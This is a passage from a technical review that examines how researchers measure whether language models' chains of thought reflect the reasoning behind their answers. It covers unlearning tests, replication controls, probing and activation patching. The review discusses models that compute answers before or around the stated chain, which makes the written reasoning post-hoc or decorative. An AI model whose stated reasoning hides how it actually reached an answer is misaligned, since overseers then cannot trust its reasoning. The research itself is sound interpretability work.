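Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea, called Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. This is the published version of the paper that proposed parametric faithfulness, meaning how fully a chain states the stored knowledge behind an answer. They called edits to the chain "inherently flawed" in the earlier version and softened this to "inherently imprecise" in the published one.

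### How FUR works

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question directly, and again after writing a chain of thought. The experimenters keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. They split the chain into sentences. Each sentence with at least two content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives or numbers) counts as a step.
3. They make a copy of the model and train it to unlearn one step, in five rounds.
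4. They ask the copy the same question with no chain and check whether its answer has changed.
5. They repeat this for every other step, starting from the original model each time.

Suppose the chain reads "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon. John Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono." One copy of the model unlearns the first sentence and another unlearns the second. If either copy no longer chooses Yoko Ono when answering directly, FUR counts the chain as faithful.

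The training method is negative preference optimisation (NPO). A cruder way to make a model forget a sentence is to run ordinary training in reverse, so that every update makes the sentence's words less likely. Nothing limits how far this goes, and it often ruins the model. NPO compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and pushes less hard as the words become less likely:

NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

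Here p_new is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a content word given the preceding text, p_old is the frozen copy's probability for the same word, and β is 0.1. The two probabilities are equal at the start, so NPO pushes the word's probability down as hard as reversed training would. Once the word is a thousand times less likely than it was at the start, the push is about a third weaker.

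Tutek and colleagues added a second term that penalises changes to the model's predictions on four steps from other questions' chains. They also updated only the second matrix in each layer's MLP (a small network that processes each token separately), because earlier research had found that these matrices act as memory.

### Checking the unlearning and scoring the chain

Weak unlearning leaves the fact in place, and strong unlearning damages the rest of the model. Two scores track this:

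- Efficacy = (p_before − p_after) / p_before, where p is the probability the model gives to the step, adjusted for length.
- Specificity = the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset on which the model's answer stays the same.

For each model and dataset, the experimenters chose the learning rate (the size of each update) that gave the highest efficacy while keeping specificity at about 95% or more. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, efficacy was 43.2% and specificity 98.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a check on general ability, went from 63.9% to 63.8%.

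Efficacy varied from 11.0% to 72.1% across models and datasets, so the models could still produce the steps they had supposedly unlearned. Tutek and colleagues chose only to make a step less likely, because reducing its probability to zero would probably have harmed the model's fluency.

They then scored whole chains and individual steps:

- Hard score = 1 if unlearning at least one step changes the answer, and 0 otherwise.
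- Soft score of a step = p(y | original model) − p(y | model after unlearning that step), where y is the original answer.

If unlearning a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the step's soft score is 0.6. The score is negative when unlearning a step makes the original answer more likely, as happened with some steps. In a study of 100 steps, the correlation between a step's soft score and how strongly people thought it supported the answer was only 0.15.

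A hard score of 0 may occur because the unlearning failed, because the model had another route to the same answer, or because the chain does not state the knowledge behind the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the share of chains that score 1 as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided each changed answer came from a valid intervention. Having another route to the answer is also a form of redundancy, this time between two parts of the weights.

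### The comparison with adding mistakes

The experiments used four small open models and about 250 questions from each of five datasets. Besides ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA, these included a set of questions about sports. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the answer changed, first for FUR and then for planted mistakes:

| Questions | LLaMA-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
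|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6 / 16.2 | 64.4 / 31.1 | 40.0 / 31.6 | 39.1 / 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.3 / 18.0 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 46.2 / 38.5 |
| Sports | 29.3 / 30.0 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 54.0 / 52.2 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7 / 32.3 | 71.0 / 48.3 | 48.2 / 30.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.5 / 25.0 | 85.7 / 32.9 | 44.4 / 30.3 | 29.1 / 31.9 |

FUR gave the higher figure in 15 of the 20 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues took this as a sign that editing the chain may underestimate faithfulness.

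The selection of questions makes that hard to conclude. For every question in the table, the model gives the same answer with or without a chain, so r, the chance that it can recompute the answer, is effectively 1. A planted mistake can change the answer only if the model follows the false text over an answer it could have given anyway. Tutek and colleagues recognise a related problem with truncation and filler tests, which would label all of these chains post-hoc.

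The selection also drops every question on which the chain changed the model's answer, and those are the questions where the model most clearly used its chain.

Their version of adding mistakes may also have produced fewer changes than Lanham and colleagues' version, because the model answered with the rest of its original chain still in place instead of writing a new ending. In one example, the question is whether Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The planted mistake is that Eminem is a talented mathematician, but a later sentence still says that clever rhymes about numbers are not the same as solving complex problems. The model could take its answer from that sentence, much as Garcia's models copied theirs from the last line.

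Most importantly, the two tests measure different things. FUR scores an answer that the model gives without reading its chain. If unlearning Lennon's name changes that answer, the model was retrieving the name from its weights when it had no chain, but it may still have read the name from the chain when it had one. To get around this, Tutek and colleagues assume that if the answers with and without a chain agree, the internal reasoning is the same too. But a model can reach the same answer in different ways.

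A high FUR score is a reason for caution when editing chains. It suggests that the weights also hold the step's information in a form the model can use, so deleting the step from the chain may have no effect even if the model had been reading it.

### Did the answers change for the right reason?

Stronger unlearning changed more answers. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B on 30 questions from ARC-Challenge, with learning rates relative to the smallest:

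| Learning rate | Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 99.1 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 98.9 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 35.2 | 97.6 | 46.7 |
| 30 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 60.0 |
| 50 | 75.7 | 81.2 | 70.0 |

Across all models, datasets and learning rates, the correlation between efficacy and the share of answers changed was 0.889. Tutek and colleagues read this as evidence that the chains were generally faithful, since the more thoroughly a model forgot a step, the more often its answer changed. But stronger training also disturbs the rest of the model, which would produce the same pattern. At the lowest learning rate, the model was almost as likely to generate the steps as before, yet two of the 30 answers still changed.

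Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with two controls. In one, the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length from elsewhere in the dataset's chains, with as little shared vocabulary as possible. In the other, it unlearned the real step with its words in random order, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the meaning. They repeated the FUR experiment on four of the five datasets, leaving out TruthfulQA, and added a model with 70 billion parameters. These are the average percentages of answers that changed:

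| Model | Real step | Irrelevant step | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 22.8 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, unlearning an irrelevant sentence changed about 60% as many answers as unlearning the real step. When asked which object refracts light, for example, the model chose eyeglasses. Its answer changed after it unlearned a step saying that eyeglasses are a great example of such an object, but also after it unlearned a sentence about things taking years or decades to decompose.

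The irrelevant sentences did not work by accidentally removing the real step. Their efficacy against it was only 11% of what direct unlearning achieved.

The hard score's counting rule probably explains much of why so many answers changed even though specificity stayed mostly above 95%. A question counts if its answer changes after any step, in any of the five rounds. On ARC-Challenge, LLaMA-3-8B wrote about 4.4 steps per chain, which gives each answer about 22 chances to change. Specificity of 98.3% implies that an unrelated answer changes 1.7% of the time. At that rate, about 31% of answers would change at least once if the 22 chances were independent, and about 7% would if all five rounds for a step always agreed. The irrelevant-step control gave 22.3%, which is between these two estimates.

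The same rule favours long chains. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of steps, but they also rose in both controls. A model that writes more sentences can therefore look more faithful just because there are more sentences to unlearn.

### FUR after the correction

Mitsuhashi and colleagues subtract the control from the original score:

Adjusted score = share changed after the real step − share changed after the control

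The table sets their adjusted scores for LLaMA-3-8B beside the adding-mistakes results from Tutek and colleagues. All figures are percentages or differences between percentages.

| Questions | FUR, original study | FUR, replication | Adjusted for irrelevant step | Adjusted for shuffled words | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6 | 40.6 | 18.3 | 13.2 | 16.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.3 | 43.1 | 19.3 | 14.2 | 18.0 |
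| Sports | 29.3 | 26.9 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 30.0 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7 | 34.4 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 32.3 |

Most of FUR's advantage on this model disappears after the irrelevant-step adjustment. Its lead shrinks from 23 points to 2 on ARC-Challenge and from 26 points to 1 on OpenBookQA, and it falls well behind on the other two datasets. After the shuffled-word adjustment, FUR is behind on all four.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the test that adds mistakes has no matching control. Some of the changed answers may come from disturbing the text rather than from the particular error. In a paraphrasing test by Tutek and colleagues, harmless rewording changed LLaMA-3-8B's answer on only 1.6% to 2.6% of questions in these datasets. That suggests disturbing the text has little effect, but a rewording contains no false statement that could mislead a model that had been ignoring its chain. A closer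 control would add a mistake to a sentence that is irrelevant to the question. The adjusted scores also come from a replication, so the two sets of results may not cover exactly the same questions.

Subtraction may also remove too much. If general damage and the loss of the fact act independently, some answers would have changed for either reason, and subtracting the control rate removes all of them. Correcting for this overlap raises LLaMA-3-8B's average from 14.2% to 18.2%, calculated as (36.3 − 22.1) / (100 − 22.1). On ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, FUR would then lead by about seven points, still far below the original gap.

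Mitsuhashi and colleagues say it is debatable whether their adjustment isolates the side effects of unlearning. A model may infer the original sentence from its shuffled words, in which case the shuffled-word control also removes some of the real knowledge. Some irrelevant sentences may also change the weights more than others of the same length.

The controls matter for other studies that use FUR. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to questions where a model had followed a planted hint without mentioning it. For every dataset and type of hint, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B chains they could test had a step whose unlearning changed the answer. They concluded that chains that don't mention the hint often remain relevant to the answer. But in the replication, unlearning irrelevant sentences changed 45.6% of the same model's answers on ordinary questions. If its answers to hinted questions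 change as easily, a result near 50% is weak evidence that the chain stated anything the model relied on.

The same caution applies to a study that used FUR as a training target. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* describes sampling several chains for each question, scoring them, and training three small models on the highest-scoring ones. Contextual faithfulness is how far the answer depends on the chain's text. Training on an unlearning score improved measures of it in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training on editing scores improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48, so the two properties seem related. But the unlearning score had no irrelevant-step control, so training that merely made a model easier to disrupt could have raised it too.

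### Alternative routes in larger models

For LLaMA-3-70B, unlearning the real step changed the answer only 1.9 percentage points more often than unlearning an irrelevant one. On StrategyQA, unlearning the irrelevant step changed more answers (29.7%) than unlearning the real one (25.0%).

Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more "detour" routes to an answer, so losing one piece of knowledge matters less. A large model might link *Imagine* to Yoko Ono through Lennon, through her part in writing it, or through a memorised association between the two names. Unlearning the first link would leave the others. FUR was supposed to prevent a model from using stored knowledge to get around an edit to its chain, but the model could get around unlearning in the same way, using the links that remain in its weights.

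The paper hypothesizes that the model has several routes to the answer, and leaves the testing to future work. Another possibility is that the learning rates didn't suit this model, because they were reused from the 8-billion-parameter model. The paper argues from its efficacy and specificity checks that the unlearning was neither too strong nor too weak. One way to test the hypothesis would be to unlearn several routes together. If the answer survives unlearning each route separately but not all of them together, and also survives unlearning the same number of irrelevant facts, the model probably had several routes.

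### Unlearning a fact and editing it out of the chain

FUR changes the weights and takes the chain away. The tests in earlier sections change the chain and leave the weights alone. An experimenter could do both, removing each copy of a fact separately and then removing the two together:

1. The original model writes a chain, and the experimenter saves it up to the point where it would name the answer.
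2. One copy of the model unlearns the fact that Lennon performed *Imagine*. Another unlearns an irrelevant fact, as a control.
3. All three models read the question and the saved chain, and answer immediately.
4. They answer again with every mention of Lennon deleted from the chain.

Suppose the experimenter does this with many such questions and gets the following results (the numbers are invented):

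| Model | Accuracy, chain intact (%) | Accuracy, fact deleted from chain (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 85 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact unlearned | 92 | 80 | 12 |
| Relevant fact unlearned | 90 | 25 | 65 |

Deleting the fact from the chain lowers the original model's score by only 10 points, but the same deletion lowers it by 65 points once the fact has also been removed from the weights. Subtracting the control's drop gives an estimate of 53 points for how much of the deletion's effect the stored knowledge had masked.

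Like the comparison of real and synthetic worlds, the estimate assumes that the model uses its chain of thought equally in both conditions. But a model may depend more on the chain for the name of who performed *Imagine* once that fact is removed from its weights. The 65-point drop shows that the altered model uses the sentence, but the original model may have relied on the fact stored in its weights.

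In the column for the intact chain, a large fall in accuracy would be good evidence that the model hadn't been using the sentence that names Lennon. If accuracy had fallen to 40% when the model lost only the stored fact, for example, the model would have been relying mainly on its weights and would have failed to switch to the chain. A small fall, as in the table, fits both a model that was reading the chain all along and one that switched to it.

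The design's main advantage over synthetic facts is that it keeps the original questions and the model's own chain, so no unfamiliar names make the task harder. Its main weakness is that current unlearning methods are imprecise. Using fine-tuning to teach an invented fact to only one of two copies of a model would give a similar contrast without unlearning, but only for invented facts.

No published study seems to have tried this combination. The closest may be earlier work by Zaman and Srivastava, described in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They used model editing, which changes particular facts in the weights, to construct pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains, then checked whether existing measures scored the faithful ones higher. Their experiment tested the measures, whereas the combined design would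 estimate how much an editing experiment misses because of stored knowledge.

### Making the combined design work

The experimenter needs to measure how much the model has forgotten. Efficacy isn't enough, because it gives the probability of one sentence in one context, and the model may still recall the fact when the question is worded differently. A better check is to ask the model who performed *Imagine*, using several wordings and no chain, and use its answers to estimate r after unlearning.

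Even partial forgetting can narrow the range of possible values for true use. In the toy model of the flip rate, true use could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.98 when r was 0.8. If unlearning reduces r to 0.1 and the model still uses its chain 90% of the time, the flip rate rises to 0.81 and the range narrows to 0.81–0.91, though this range describes the altered model rather than the original.

Unlearning a fact can also damage the model's ability to use a word in it. If the model gets worse at using the name "Lennon" anywhere, it may also fail to use the sentence in the chain that contains the name. Its accuracy with the chain intact would then fall because of this damage, not because it lost the fact. Questions about an unrelated passage that mentions Lennon would reveal the problem.

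All the models should read the chain that the original model wrote, since unlearning can change what a model writes. Tutek and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare chains from before and after unlearning, and it judged that they supported different answers in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Those figures cover only cases where unlearning had changed the model's answer both with and without a chain, so it is unsurprising that the new chain supports the new answer. But in the replication, unlearning an irrelevant sentence also changed the chains considerably. Conversely, *R-TOFU* (2025), a study of unlearning in reasoning models, includes an example of a chain that still contains the target reasoning after the model has supposedly unlearned it.

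The method suits facts better than calculations. Numbers and operators appear in many unrelated problems, so making a model less likely to write "0.24 × 0.3" may not remove its ability to do that multiplication, and may disrupt other calculations. For the Huhulian problem, removing the figures from the question would work better.

Unlearning also requires access to the weights, which rules out most frontier models, and it takes longer when the chain has more steps. For chains that averaged between four and ten sentences, Tutek and colleagues needed about two and a half hours per model and dataset for the unlearning alone, and nearly 18 hours for the full evaluation. Reasoning models can write hundreds of sentences per question, so an experimenter would have to choose a few important facts to unlearn rather than work through the whole chain.

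## Checking inside the model which source supplied the answer

Deleting a sentence or unlearning a fact shows what a model does in a new situation. A researcher with access to the weights can also record what happened inside the model in the original run. Each layer produces a hidden state for each token, a list of thousands of numbers that later layers can use to process that token and the ones after it. If the model retrieved Lennon's name before writing it in the chain, these numbers may show it.

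A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one particular piece of information from a model's hidden states. For example, a researcher could collect the model's hidden states on questions about songs by 20 performers, train a probe to identify the performer, and test it on songs left out of training. If the probe predicts Lennon when the model has only read the question about *Imagine*, the model has probably retrieved his name from its weights.

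Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another. Suppose a researcher saves the states for "Bob Marley" from one chain and inserts them where another chain says "John Lennon". The text still reads "John Lennon", but if the model now answers "Rita Marley", it took the performer's name from the inserted states.

Patching also creates a new run, so it doesn't observe the original directly. But with patching, unlike with text editing, the researcher can change one source of information and hold others at their values from the original run. Detecting preemption, as in the hospital with a backup generator, requires this kind of test.

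### When an answer becomes readable

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used both methods on small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The letters, digits and operators varied at random, so a model could not have stored the answer as a fact. It could still have calculated the answer while reading the question, and they used the probes to test for this.

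They trained a separate probe for each token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems, and tested it on another 2,000. No calculation appeared in both sets. Otherwise a probe could have learned that "1 + 2" goes with 3 and supplied the answer itself. These are the best accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Problem | Value | Before the chain (%) | During the chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | A | 35.8 | 100 |
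| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 50.5 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | A | 17.9 | 97.4 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | A | 18.1 | 100 |

In the two-step problem, accuracy for B passed 90% in the part of the chain that states "B = 5", and accuracy for A passed 90% in the part that states "A = 6". Each value became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it. The order was the same in eight other models.

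Kudo and colleagues then patched one equation at a time, replacing its hidden states in blocks of four layers with states from a problem that had different numbers. Patches to the chain could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, while patches to the question had little effect. The model relied mainly on the most recent occurrence of the information it needed. To write "A = 1 + 5", for example, it depended on the earlier "B = 5" in the chain.

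Patching the question had only a weak effect, but this is poor evidence that the model had stopped using the question, because the chain had already repeated "B = 2 + 3" and the patch left that copy in place. The effect of patching the chain is better evidence that the model used the chain, because the model followed it even though the question still contained the correct numbers. Since the answer also mostly could not be read from inside the model beforehand, these models very probably used their chains.

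That conclusion may not extend far beyond these problems. The models had seen three worked examples in the same format, and the experimenters fixed the surrounding text during patching, so the models could not write a correction. A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

### Answers that exist before the chain

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) got a very different result in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which used questions with two possible answers. They trained probes on the last token before the chain and measured performance as AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where guessing gives 0.5. Across five small models, AUC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and at least 0.993 for judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction.

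The two studies are compatible. Kudo and colleagues point out that a model can answer many of the factual and social questions from stored knowledge, while logical deduction, like the arithmetic in their own study, requires more work during the chain of thought.

A model that has an answer before it writes its chain of thought may still use the chain. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with "...", at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. They took this to mean that the answer usually didn't depend on the chain, but this test only measures whether the model needs the chain to reach its answer. When they instead supplied a misleading chain, more than half of the answers on the anachronisms task changed for every model. The models had an answer almost ready before the chain, but the chain could still change it.

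Cox and colleagues also steered the models by adding a fixed set of numbers to their hidden states to push them towards "yes" or "no". Pushing along the direction the probe had found changed answers more often than pushing in unrelated directions. In one example, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and then gave the answer this implied, so the push could have changed the answer through the chain. In other cases the chain stayed correct and the answer didn't follow from it, which suggests a route to the answer that bypasses the chain. But they steered at every token, including the answer itself, so the push may have acted on the answer directly.

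*Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a similar pattern during the chain of thought, where models keep writing after a probe can read a confident answer. The extra text may be unnecessary, or the model may be checking its answer and would have changed it if the check had failed.

### Readable information can go unused

A model's mistakes are some of the best evidence that it can fail to use information a probe can read. When Llama 3.2 3B got an arithmetic problem wrong, Kudo and colleagues often found that a probe could read the correct value at an earlier point.

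*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied hidden states from single tokens of a chain into a run where the model had to answer the same school mathematics problem directly. This sometimes led to a correct answer even when the original chain had been wrong, so the states contained information that could help solve the problem but that the model had not used successfully the first time.

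Inserting states in this way tests whether they are sufficient to produce the answer. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein did something similar with selected features of the hidden states. This raised the probability of the correct answer in a 2.8-billion-parameter model but not in a 70-million-parameter one. They took the features from the end of a prompt containing worked solutions, so the experiment shows the effect of those examples more than the effect of a chain the model wrote itself.

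### A score for bypassing the chain

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tried to measure how much of an answer depends on the chain. (The same study has also appeared as *Bypassing the Rationale*.) They replaced the hidden states at the chain's tokens with states from a run without a chain, and recorded how far the log-probability of a fixed answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of random tokens elsewhere in the prompt. They combined the two drops into a score for chain-mediated influence (CMI):

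CMI = (chain drop − control drop) / (chain drop + control drop)

Negative CMI scores are set to zero, and the bypass score is 1 − CMI. If patching the chain lowers the log-probability by 3 and the control lowers it by 1, CMI is 0.5.

| Questions | Number | CMI |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 2 | 0 for both |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 0 to 0.13 |
| Logic | 3 | 0 to 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20 | 0 to 0.87, average 0.37 |
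| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 10 | 0 to 0.01 |

The first three rows are for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also reported near-total bypass on StrategyQA and concluded that models often compute their answers by a separate internal route.

The prompts don't support that conclusion for TruthfulQA. The version "with a chain" contained only the question, the sentence "Let's think step by step" and the answer, so the model had no reasoning to use or bypass. The StrategyQA prompts included relevant facts, but placed them before "Let's think step by step", and the study defines the chain as starting at that sentence. The patches therefore seem to have missed the facts.

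The experimenters supplied real reasoning in the GSM8K prompts. The model was DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model with about 800 million parameters. It gave the correct answer a baseline probability below 1% on every problem, so the scores describe changes in the probability of answers it was very unlikely to give.

The formula can also mislead. If patching the chain and patching the control tokens each lower the log-probability by 5, CMI is 0, although the chain patch had a large effect. If the drops are 0.02 and 0, CMI is 1, although the chain patch had almost no effect. Reporting both drops would avoid this problem.

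Even with better prompts, a score of zero wouldn't show that the model had bypassed its chain of thought, because the patched model could still recompute the answer from the question. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues caution that a low average score doesn't rule out a causal contribution, since some of their arithmetic problems had low averages but high scores in a few layers.

### Predicting what a model will do after an edit

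Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether Gemma-2-9B-IT would silently bypass a planted error, correct it or follow it. They used hidden states from just before, at and just after the error. The best probe for silent bypass was right 79.4% of the time, compared with about 67% for always predicting the more common label. The best probe for following the error was right 86.2% of the time.

These figures are limited by how the cases were labelled. A probe for all three behaviours reached 99.9% with labels from a keyword rule, but only 75.0% on the same hidden states with labels from a language model. Most of the original success came from patterns in the faulty labels. On 198 cases labelled by a person, the bypass probe was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing "bypass".

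A probe can also predict bypass by detecting the type of question. Gemma bypassed nearly all errors in school mathematics, so a probe that detected only the subject would do well there. On the human-labelled cases, the probe beat the simple guess by 21 points on MMLU, matched it on GSM8K and scored 6 points below it on BIG-Bench Hard.

Jia and Mu then tried to change the behaviour by steering. Steering along a single direction didn't turn any of 726 silent bypasses into another behaviour, and it had almost no effect on cases where the model followed the error. Combining eight directions at the strongest setting changed 14 of 57 such cases (24.6%). Other interventions might work better, but these results give little reason to think the probes had found the mechanism that determines which behaviour occurs.

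The probes' predictions are also about runs that already contain an error, so predicting that Gemma will recover from a false step doesn't show whether it had relied on the true step.

### Patching can trigger backup routes

Removing an internal component can make later ones compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this when attention layers were disabled during factual recall. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it for single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation was usually partial, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss. A small effect from a patch can therefore understate what the patched component was doing.

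Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation comes from components that already opposed the main signal in the normal run, rather than from a backup switching on. They found such components on true-or-false questions. Suppose the main component adds 5 points to an answer's score and an opposing component subtracts 2. When the main component is removed, the opposing one has nothing to oppose and stops subtracting, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5.

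Ahmad and colleagues tested whether later components were backups or counterweights by weakening the main signal in stages. A backup should stay idle until the signal falls far enough, while a counterweight should weaken steadily as the signal does. Of 81 later components, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. This makes preemption a less likely explanation in these cases, but the study didn't test facts written in a chain of thought.

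Either way, a researcher can hold later components at their original outputs so they can't react to the patch. Rushing and Nanda did this to measure how much of the compensation came from the step that rescales hidden states. However, this method mixes states from two runs, which may make the model behave in ways it normally wouldn't.

### Probing for the source itself

A probe could be trained to detect where Lennon's name came from, rather than whether the name is readable. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built training data for this from Wikipedia passages. They removed names the model already knew, so it had to recall them, and left in names it didn't know, so it had to read them from the passage.

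Brink and colleagues' best probes distinguished the two cases with an F1 score of about 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of the probes' success. Earlier studies had often trained such probes on knowledge conflicts. Brink and colleagues avoided this because a conflict also makes the model choose between sources, and a probe may learn to detect that choice rather than the source.

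When applying such a probe to a chain, the researcher has to probe the source of the linking name rather than the final answer. In the *Imagine* example, the linking name is Lennon's, and the model retrieves Yoko Ono's name from its weights whether it read Lennon's name or recalled it. A probe on the final answer would therefore output "weights" in both cases. The probe's training data also contain no cases where both sources are available, which are the cases that matter for redundancy.

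Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, did include such cases. They asked four models for facts such as the capital of France, then asked whether the answer came from a document in the prompt or from the model's own knowledge. The models named the document as the source when it stated the answer, and named their own knowledge when the document was irrelevant, though they gave the same answer both times.

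Replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its report of the source. In the cases that met the study's criteria, copying the stored states for the question and answer from one run to the other always changed the report, even though the question and answer were worded identically in both runs. The models had therefore kept some internal record related to the source. But a supporting document makes the evidence available whether or not the model uses it, and Afendulev and colleagues say their comparison can't separate the evidence being available from the model using it.

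### Combining internal and behavioural tests

The closest existing design is in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, where Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested the same steps with both a text edit and a patch. Their prompts contained linked facts about made-up names, and the model wrote out each link. They changed one fact so that a step would produce a different name, then copied the hidden states for that name into the original run. Other facts in the prompt determined what the new answer should be.

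For Qwen3-4B, the patch produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for patches at random positions and 0% for patches made after the answer. The model could have reread the original facts, which remained in the prompt, but it usually followed the patched step. This is strong evidence that it could take information from its own chain, though a patch that contradicts the prompt may mislead a model that would otherwise have ignored the step.

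For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane concluded that the smaller model's reasoning becomes decorative as questions get harder. The model may instead follow the patched step and then make a mistake on the unfamiliar path to the new answer.

Separating use from recomputation for a stored fact would take three tests on the same question. In the *Imagine* example:

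1. Delete the sentence that names Lennon and make the model answer immediately.
2. Restore the sentence and replace the hidden states for Lennon's name in the chain, holding the model's own recall of the name at its original values.
3. Replace the recalled name and hold the chain's states at their original values.

Biran and colleagues could often recover the recalled name at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine", so that may be a good place to look for it. The replacement states should come from a neutral phrase such as "a musician", because using "Bob Marley" would create a conflict that the original run didn't have.

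| After deleting the sentence | Replacing the chain's copy | Replacing the recalled copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Changes the answer | No effect | The model used the chain and recomputed the name after the deletion |
| Same answer | No effect | Changes the answer | The model used its weights and ignored the sentence |
| Same answer | Lowers the answer's probability | Lowers the answer's probability | The model drew on both |
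| Same answer | No effect | No effect | Either copy was enough, or the model took another route |
| Different answer | Changes the answer | No effect | The model used the sentence and needed it |

A fourth test, replacing both copies together, can help with the second-to-last row. If the answer changes, either copy alone was probably enough. If it doesn't, the model may have linked *Imagine* directly to Yoko Ono, or the patches may have missed the states that mattered, because the model could store the recalled name in several places or retrieve it again while reading the chain.

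The researcher should first try the method on cases where the source is known. If an invented performer's name appears only in the chain, replacing that name should change the answer. If the chain contains only an irrelevant sentence, replacing the model's internal states for that sentence should not change the answer, but replacing the name recalled from stored knowledge should. Patches that fail these checks can't show where Lennon's name came from.
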